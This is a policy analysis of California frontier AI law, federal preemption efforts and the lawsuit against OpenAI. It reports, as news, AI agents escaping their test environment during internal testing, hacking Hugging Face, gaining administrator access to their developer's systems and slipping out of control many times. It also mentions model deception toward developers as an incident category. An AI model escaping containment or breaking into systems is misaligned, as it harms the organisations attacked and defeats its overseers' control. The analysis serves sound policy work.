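California can require any large developer with substantial business or assets in the state to publish, test, report and keep its promises, wherever in the country it operates. The companies' behavior in 2026 supports this, although they had already accepted most of these practices. The state probably can't control what a chatbot says to users elsewhere in the country, unless companies find it easier to treat all users alike. It also can't do much about a developer with no customers, staff or property in California.

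Whether a shutdown order or a research cap applies nationwide will depend on its wording, so advocates should check which companies or activities a draft covers before they work on it for a year. A cap on research "in California" could pass and change little beyond where the research takes place, while a cap on research by any company selling models in the state would be much harder to avoid. Companies would also have much more reason to challenge the broader cap in court.

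## How strong California's rules are and how they are enforced

California can regulate the leading developers almost wherever they work, but so far it has required fairly little of them. SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required much more. Comparing that bill with the law that followed is probably the best way to see what advocates wanted but did not get.

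### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

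Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban companies from releasing models that are too dangerous. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the company's protocol allowed it.

From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards and adjusted by regulation which models the bill covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which reviews the earlier bill.

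The penalties grew with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation that caused injury, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order to make the company change what it was doing.

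### The veto and the expert report

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. The bill selected them by size and cost, although a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. In its announcement, his office faulted the bill for not being "a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risk (Governor of California, 2024).

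Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test that exempts more companies from most duties, so a governor worried about dangerous small models should have liked it less. He may have cared less about which companies SB 53 covered because a disclosure rule does little damage when it covers the wrong ones. It seems at least as likely that he objected to how much SB 1047 demanded and accepted SB 53 because it demanded less.

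On the day of the veto, Newsom named three people to help lead the state's work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report drew on research, simulations and the history of other industries, and offered principles for legislators without endorsing a bill.

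The report's central idea was "trust but verify." Governments would let companies design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, but would check what the companies told them. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues, including Cuéllar, treat SB 53 as an attempt to put this idea into law. SB 53 fits the first half of the idea better than the second. It requires companies to disclose a good deal, but before legislators passed it, they removed its main provision for checking those disclosures.

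### What legislators cut from SB 53

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the experts' recommendations, so it was a modest bill from the start. Industry groups still objected. The amended text that legislators considered in the final week was dated 5 September 2025, eight days before the Senate's final vote. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the amended version, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

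| Subject | An earlier version of SB 53 | The law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which most duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Which companies the law covers | Attorney General could adjust by regulation | Only a new statute can change it |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who handle these risks |
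| Incident reports | Some incidents counted even if they did no harm | Three of the four kinds require harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for state officials |
| Ability to shut a model down | Companies had to disclose whether they had it | Not mentioned |
| Misleading statements about risk | No exception for good faith | Exempt if reasonable and made in good faith |

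The legislature retreated on shutdown requirements within a year. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they could, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires neither the capability nor the disclosure.

Removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions also matters because AI companies often hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behavior in their models. The act protects employees who do this work from retaliation if they warn the Attorney General, but it does not protect contractors who do the same.

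Two of the cuts looked fairly technical in September 2025 but turned out to be important within a year. One narrowed the definition of an incident, and the other made risk assessments for internal models confidential.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face alerted it.

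Supporters of frontier AI laws had been warning about this kind of event, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public heard about it because OpenAI chose to announce it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later.

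The main reason is that SB 53 defines most critical safety incidents by the harm they cause. OpenAI lost control of its models, but loss of control counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack can also count, but a break-in at one technology company causes far less harm than the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

The closest category is deception by a model against its own developer, which companies must report even if it does no harm. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was running tests at the time, although a test of what a model can do is not necessarily designed to make it deceive anyone. The state could perhaps have argued that the category applied, but a company deciding in July whether it had to report would have had many reasons to conclude that it did not.

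Legislators created much of this gap when they limited several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonable risk applied mainly to releasing or using a model, with an exception for training and reasonable evaluation. A shutdown switch would not have helped until OpenAI knew something was wrong. An auditor might have noticed weak monitoring beforehand, but the bill's annual audits would have been in their first year.

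### OpenAI's request

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

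OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. In one respect it is much broader than SB 53, because the word "could" means that nobody has to be hurt.

OpenAI's proposal is otherwise narrow. It would not cover an escape that affected only the developer's own computers, even though the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. People who worry about loss of control have reason to care about such an incident at least as much as a break-in elsewhere, since a developer that can't control its own systems may not be able to stop the next escape. The proposal also would not bring in outside auditors or raise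 the maximum penalty.

OpenAI's emphasis on models in training could also mislead legislators about what needs fixing. SB 53 already covers internal use to some extent, since a framework has to address it and the state's incident form has to include a question about whether it was involved. If legislators extended the reporting duty to every model in training but kept the requirement of death or bodily injury, a repeat of the July attack would still go unreported. Changing the injury requirement is more important and would take only a few words.

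### Two laws, an order and a set of recommendations

The state responded to the summer's incidents with a good deal of activity, very little of which binds the companies yet.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do because of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report some incidents |
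| SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Nothing, but they may volunteer for assessment |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Nothing, but AI auditors must register from 2029 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Order to state agencies, 18 September 2026 | Nothing |
| AI safety report | Recommendations, 18 November 2026 | Nothing unless the state acts on them |

Moses describes SB 813's independent verification organizations as a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors. A company that expects to do well has the most reason to volunteer, so the assessments may reveal more about careful developers than careless ones. SB 813 and AB 1405 would both be useful if California later made audits mandatory, because the state would already have a way to approve auditors and hold them to independence standards.

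The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives instructions to agencies and states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large developers, to carry out periodic audits
- having safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
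- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the incidents of the summer

The last item would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. It would probably go further than OpenAI's proposal because it is not limited to attacks on other organizations.

The recommendations went well beyond these questions. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute. According to the Governor of California, the report calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, besides state-set standards, emergency shutdown orders and the cap on recursive self-improvement. Companies would also need verified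 plans for containing and shutting down their models.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to test their models, get outside audits and be able to turn a model off. The shutdown order and the cap go further than that bill, which did not let an official order a shutdown without going to court and did not limit the use of AI in AI research.

The standards would also apply to all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. But smaller companies, which SB 53 exempts from most of its duties, would have much more reason to oppose them.

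These are still recommendations, and a bill to enact them next year would have to give each one a definition, a threshold and a penalty. Most of the weakening of SB 53 came from changes to its definitions, thresholds and penalties.

### What the Office of Emergency Services can do

Developers and members of the public file SB 53 reports with the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal linked on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

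After that, the office can do very little on its own. SB 53 lets it pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. If a report is incomplete, the office can ask for more, but the act doesn't let it demand further documents, enter a laboratory or tell a company to change anything.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this system has worked in 2026 because the reports are confidential and the office has not yet published its first anonymized summary, which is due in January. A low number of incidents in that summary could mean that few happened, that companies failed to report them, or that the definition left most of them out. After July, the last explanation seems quite likely.

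The office also needs people who understand frontier models, and it has to compete for them with employers that pay far more. SB 53 included no money for staff, so any funding had to come through the ordinary budget. The contributors to the report by Ziosi and colleagues illustrate the competition on a small scale. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who helped lead the original expert report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Because the office's job is new and specialized, one good hire could make a large difference, but the state is unlikely to attract such people often.

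The office could learn most from the summaries of internal risks, because the July attack began with models that OpenAI was using internally. Internal models can be more dangerous than the public versions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies sometimes give their own staff models with better capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four subjects: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards are in place, and who is responsible for decisions. It suggests that companies could use this list for the private reports that SB 53 requires. The Office of Emergency Services designs the system for submitting the summaries, so it could ask for this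 information now. A company might refuse, but it would have to refuse a state agency openly. A small safety group might be able to improve the law with few resources, and without passing a bill, by persuading the office to ask better questions.

Ziosi and colleagues think that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is hard to dispute after July.

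### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The suit is the most forceful action California has taken against a frontier developer over catastrophic risk. Its caption cites two much older and more general laws instead of SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

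Under the first law, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He says the company described strict controls and constant oversight of its tests but ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the test environment. His nuisance claim is that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Nuisance law can apply broadly. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from homes. But no court has yet decided whether nuisance law covers testing AI models.

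SB 53 could still affect the case indirectly. A plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to sue over a business practice that violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim even if the complaint's caption doesn't list SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include the framework OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53, the same conduct could violate both SB 53 and the unfair competition law.

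The remedies probably explain why Bonta preferred the older laws. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and doesn't provide for court orders against a developer, except in whistleblower cases. In the complaint, Bonta asks for an injunction, civil penalties and an end to the alleged nuisance. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would matter far more than a $1 million fine.

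OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some merit, since other companies' models also escaped, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

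The investigation has already produced information that the public did not get from SB 53. The California Attorney General says OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power has trouble finding out what happened inside a frontier lab. The Office of Emergency Services, which has no such power under SB 53, would presumably have more trouble.

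Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but private groups can also sue under the unfair competition law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The groups are asking for a court order, not money. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property themselves, which could be difficult for groups whose complaint is about danger to the public.

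All of this slightly weakens the argument for spending a year on legislation in Sacramento. The laws Bonta is suing under existed long before any AI safety group lobbied there, and most other states have similar ones. If the suit succeeds, a judge could impose safety requirements on OpenAI that the legislature has never managed to enact. But such a lawsuit can take years, would directly bind only OpenAI, and starts after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor substitute for a rule that every developer has to follow before it runs the test.

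### A first step, or a substitute

Supporters of SB 53 usually describe it as a first step. Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step that should not be the last, and they expect the evidence it produces to help legislators write better rules. The sequence of events looks encouraging, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and by November the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was proposing stronger rules.

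But the evidence that moved him did not come from SB 53. His September order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. The central case became public because OpenAI announced it, although SB 53 would have let the company keep quiet. So California may be moving from transparency to binding rules, but mainly because of the incidents and the alarm they caused. It would probably have moved in the same direction without SB 53, although it would have started without a legal definition of a frontier developer or an office to receive reports.

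On a less generous reading, transparency replaced rules that the legislature had already approved. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026. SB 53 first postponed audits to 2030 and then dropped them. If legislators require audits in 2027 and the requirement takes effect in January 2028, developers will have gone two years without the outside checks that both chambers voted for in 2024. SB 53's findings also read less like the start of a larger program than supporters might wish. They state an intention to create more transparency and leave collective safety to depend partly on developers "taking due care."

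This reading depends on advocates having had a better option in 2025, and they probably did not. The governor had vetoed the stronger bill, and nobody had the votes to override him. Advocates who refused to support a transparency law might well have ended up with nothing. SB 53 clearly took the place of binding rules that year, but those rules may not have been available.

The choice will come up again in 2027, and it will be easier to get wrong. A bill that only widened the definition of an incident would close the gap that the July attack exposed. OpenAI has asked for a version of it, the governor's order pointed to it, and few companies would want to argue publicly that they should be free to conceal a cyberattack by their own models. The bill would be a real improvement, but it would also let legislators say they had responded to the Hugging Face incident without requiring any tests,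 audits or shutdown plans. Safety groups that want those requirements should decide before the session starts whether they would support the narrow bill by itself, because the companies have good reason to offer it.

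## Whether California laws provoke federal preemption or help prevent it

A strong California law would do little good if Congress overrode it a year later. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether passing one makes an override more or less likely.

The provocation claim is that a visible California law alarms the AI industry and the White House, which then seek a federal ceiling on state laws. If so, a group that wins a strong bill in Sacramento may lose both that bill and the weaker laws other states already had. The protection claim is that California's laws make a weak ceiling harder to pass because they give Congress a standard to compare a federal bill with, create allies who want to keep them, and get companies used to complying.

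California laws could both provoke more attempts at federal preemption and make those attempts less likely to succeed, so the number of attempts is by itself a poor test of whether the laws make preemption more likely.

### The attempts since 2025

Republicans in Congress began with the broadest proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that they put into the budget bill in spring 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some Republicans had turned against it, including Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who worried about states' rights and about losing existing protections, according to The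 Hill's *‘We have no peers’*.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act that September. The act would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, but it would not preempt state laws. Cruz wanted to override state laws too, and said the same month that the moratorium was "not dead at all."

In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republicans then tried to add a ten-year ban on state rules to the annual defense bill. That failed too, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look for other places to put it. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December.

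In March 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would write the order into statute and create a single federal rulebook, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). She had opposed the moratorium, so her draft suggests that some of the 99 senators objected to its terms more than to preemption itself. Two days later, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* described the framework as essentially a wish list.

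On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer does before deployment. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

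The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July, would have restricted states more narrowly, by stopping them from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan switched to a federal floor on 19 November.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
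|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Would block most of them for ten years | Dead since 1 July 2025 |
| September 2025 | SANDBOX Act | None directly | Not enacted |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the defense bill | Would block them for ten years | Dead since early December 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action against them | In force, but cannot override a state law by itself |
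| 18 March 2026 | Blackburn's draft | Would replace many with one federal rulebook | Not enacted |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress to override many of them | A recommendation |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Would block rules on model development for three years | Its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would block new duties in three areas | In committee, with a rewrite under way that lets stronger state laws stand |

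### What the December 2025 order does

The order makes three complaints about state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Some laws force "ideological bias" into models. And some regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It gives these instructions:

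- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state AI laws.
- States on the list lose their share of certain leftover federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
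- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft may not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

SB 53 could fall under several of these instructions even though the order does not mention it. The Commerce list must include laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A federal disclosure standard would overlap with much of SB 53. A grant condition might stop enforcement without any ruling on SB 53's validity, because an agency could ask California to promise not to enforce the law while the state receives the money.

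The FTC's statement under the order was due by 11 March 2026, but the commissioners did not vote to seek comments on a proposed version until 1 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the proposal treats a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

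Federal pressure may still have helped weaken Colorado's law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so federal pressure was probably only part of the reason.

### Did California start it?

SB 53 did not cause the proposed moratorium, which the Senate killed more than two months before California's legislature passed the bill. No state had a frontier AI law when the Senate acted. Earlier California legislation may still have contributed, because the legislature had passed SB 1047 the year before over the objections of several large AI companies. The state had also passed many AI laws. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) cites a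 Stanford count of 42 over ten years, more than any other state.

Better evidence of provocation comes from September 2025, when SB 53 was close to passing. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported being told that the White House saw the bill as "another reason" to push for a federal block. A week or two later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration did not want California to set AI rules for the whole country. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican in the House, said at a hearing that a national framework was needed to prevent that. An analyst told The Hill that California's activity could strengthen the push for preemption.

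An early draft of Trump's order called California's SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law," The New Republic reported. The final text dropped that complaint but kept the one about Colorado.

These statements show that SB 53 gave supporters of preemption another argument, but not that it changed what anyone did. Albergotti's phrase implies that the White House already had reasons, and his report relies on an unnamed source. The administration also had political reasons to single out California, since Newsom is a likely rival for the presidency in 2028 and has presented himself as Trump's opposite on AI.

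The White House would probably have fought state AI laws even if California had passed none, since it opposed a mild bill from its own party in Utah, a state Trump won easily. A Republican legislator there sponsored the AI transparency bill in early 2026 and presented it as a way to protect children. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* calls the bill fairly light-touch and says AI companies did not seem worried about it, but the White House declared itself "categorically opposed."

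SB 53 probably strengthened the existing campaign for federal preemption a little. A harsher law, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement, might provoke a much stronger reaction, and the reaction to SB 53 is weak evidence about whether it would.

### Discrimination laws and chatbot laws

Most state AI laws do not address catastrophic risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that campaigns for preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In a similar count by MultiState, only about one in a hundred of that year's bills concerned AI safety.

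CCIA's case for preemption concerns state AI laws as a whole. Its chief economist estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. But if the savings are anywhere near that large, far more of them must come from overriding laws that affect thousands of businesses than from overriding SB 53, which covers a handful of developers. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

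Discrimination laws seem to have driven the executive branch's preemption efforts more than frontier laws did. The order names Colorado's law, and the FTC's proposed statement targeted laws like it. Republicans could also attack Colorado's law for forcing a political view on AI models, an argument that doesn't work against a duty to publish a safety plan.

Laws to protect children from chatbots have helped prevent preemption. Transformer cites an Institute for Family Studies poll in which 89 percent of Trump voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth. Any proposal to override child-safety laws therefore loses Republican votes, and the order exempted those laws. When preemption bills covered all AI laws, this Republican opposition also protected SB 53, because Congress could not override it without overriding the child-safety laws too.

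The House draft of June 2026 took that protection away. It left alone laws about how companies offer AI products after release, such as laws on companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper. It was most likely to override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum reaches the same conclusion, but notes that a chatbot law could also be at risk if it required changes to a model's training.

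This gives some support to a weaker version of the claim that California laws provoke preemption. Frontier AI laws probably did not start the campaign for preemption, but once three states had passed them, they became a natural subject for a narrower bill. A California group therefore can't count on the popularity of child-safety laws to protect its work.

### What the federal drafts took from SB 53

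The first evidence for the protection claim is the text of that same House draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's frontier provisions closely tracked the three state laws. They used California's computing threshold, rules for publishing and reviewing a safety framework, and deadlines for reporting incidents.

The draft was stronger than SB 53 in several respects. It would have required large developers to be audited every six months by a federally licensed organization, which would have judged both whether the company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. An event would not have had to hurt anyone to count as a critical safety incident, so developers could have been required to report an escape like the July attack on Hugging Face.

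The draft was weaker than SB 53 in other ways. It left out incidents of a model deceiving its own developer, the only kind that companies in California must report before any harm occurs. It would have placed no duties on developers with less than $50 million in revenue, who must still publish transparency reports in California. It did not give employees the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may also have been less strict. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but only the draft clearly capped the penalty for a continuing violation, at $1 million a day.

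This borrowing is fairly strong evidence that state laws shape what Congress considers a reasonable rule. In the summer of 2025, the leading proposal would have blocked state regulation for ten years and offered nothing in exchange. A year later, the leading House proposal included most of SB 53 and added audits. AI had also become more capable and more alarming in the meantime, so state laws were not the only cause, but the drafters are unlikely to have come up with so many of California's definitions on their own.

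State laws may also have allies in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. A political group tied to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also supported the bill after it passed, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect the law to be a burden.

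But a company comfortable with SB 53 might accept it as federal law and still want Congress to forbid states from passing anything stricter. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made much the same offer in July, when Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Compliance habits therefore protect the duties California has already imposed much better than its freedom to add new ones, which a group needs if it wants the November proposals enacted.

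### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show how much the risk of preemption should affect a group's choice. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose 1 is the value of the best national rule the group can imagine. California passes the rule the group wants with probability 0.5, and that rule is worth 0.6 if it survives. With probability *r*, Congress displaces it. The group then gets nothing from the new rule and also loses 0.4, the value of other state laws that go down with it. The expected value of working in California is:

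0.5 × [0.6 × (1 − *r*) − 0.4 × *r*] = 0.5 × (0.6 − *r*)

If preemption is impossible, this comes to 0.30. At *r* = 0.1 it is 0.25, and above *r* = 0.6 the California campaign does more harm than good. If the same effort in Washington would be worth 0.15, California is the better choice when *r* is below 0.3.

That break-even point depends heavily on the other inputs. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

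| Input | Starting value | Break-even *r* if halved | Break-even *r* if raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that California acts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Value of California's rule | 0.6 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Value of the federal route | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Other state law lost | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The chance that California acts and the value of its rule matter most. If either is half as large as assumed, California is at best as good a choice as Washington, even with no risk of preemption. The amount of other state law at stake matters least. A group with limited time for research should therefore probably study the bill's prospects and contents before estimating how strongly the White House will react.

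The formula also counts preemption that would have happened anyway as a loss from acting in California. Suppose the risk is 0.3 whatever California does. The older state laws are then equally exposed under either strategy, so losing them does not affect the choice. The California route is worth 0.21 in this case. Its value falls to 0.16 if the new law provokes Congress and raises the risk to 0.4, and rises to 0.26 if the law deters Congress and lowers the risk to 0.2. With these numbers, the California route is the better choice in all three cases, but only barely if the law provokes Congress.

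Another simplification is the assumption that nothing would replace the state laws if they were preempted. The June draft would have replaced state duties with federal ones. If the replacement were worth 0.5, the break-even risk would double to 0.6, because losing the state laws would do less harm.

The model also leaves out how much a small group can raise the chance that California acts, which matters more to the group than the 0.5 chance itself. It treats a rule that lasts six months the same as one that lasts ten years, though someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 might be content with a rule that survives until then. It also treats state and federal legislation as independent, although a California law may change what a federal bill contains.

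Nobody can measure *r*, but the new Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass a ceiling with nothing in return. If Congress displaces California's law in the next two years, it will probably do so in a deal that many Democrats accept.

### Trading state laws for a federal one

Some advocates would welcome such a deal if the terms were good enough. On this view, state laws are valuable partly because safety groups can give them up in exchange for strong rules everywhere. Industry has a reason to bargain because it wants one set of rules, but a group with no state laws behind it has little to offer.

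In late May 2026, the week the Illinois House passed its audit bill, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project told Transformer that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books." His group backed the California, New York and Illinois laws. Obernolte was then offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state laws. Transformer argued that audits had become the minimum for any federal deal, and that opponents of regulation had hurt themselves by delaying a deal while the states raised their standards.

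The June draft appeared about a week later and included audits. The Illinois vote probably wasn't the reason, since the sponsors could hardly have added a licensing system for auditors to a 269-page text in a week, although they may have anticipated the Illinois bill. Over the following months, the federal bill kept improving for safety groups. The July version barred fewer state laws, and the November version replaced the bar with a floor. Both kept the audits. Capitol Releases quotes an outside policy specialist who praised the July bill for combining narrower preemption with strong audits.

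These events are consistent with state laws giving advocates leverage, but other explanations fit as well. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack two days before the July bill, and one of the bill's Republican sponsors mentioned the attack when she introduced it. The November change came just after Democrats won control of Congress. And if Jung is right that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise, the sponsors would probably have had to offer something even without the state laws.

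The bargaining view and the provocation claim also both depend on how much a law burdens companies. Companies will concede little to get rid of a law that barely burdens them, so SB 53 on its own is a weak bargaining chip. A cap on recursive self-improvement would be a strong one because companies would badly want it gone, but they would also fight much harder for a federal ceiling that offered no concessions in return.

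The June draft shows several ways such a trade could go wrong:

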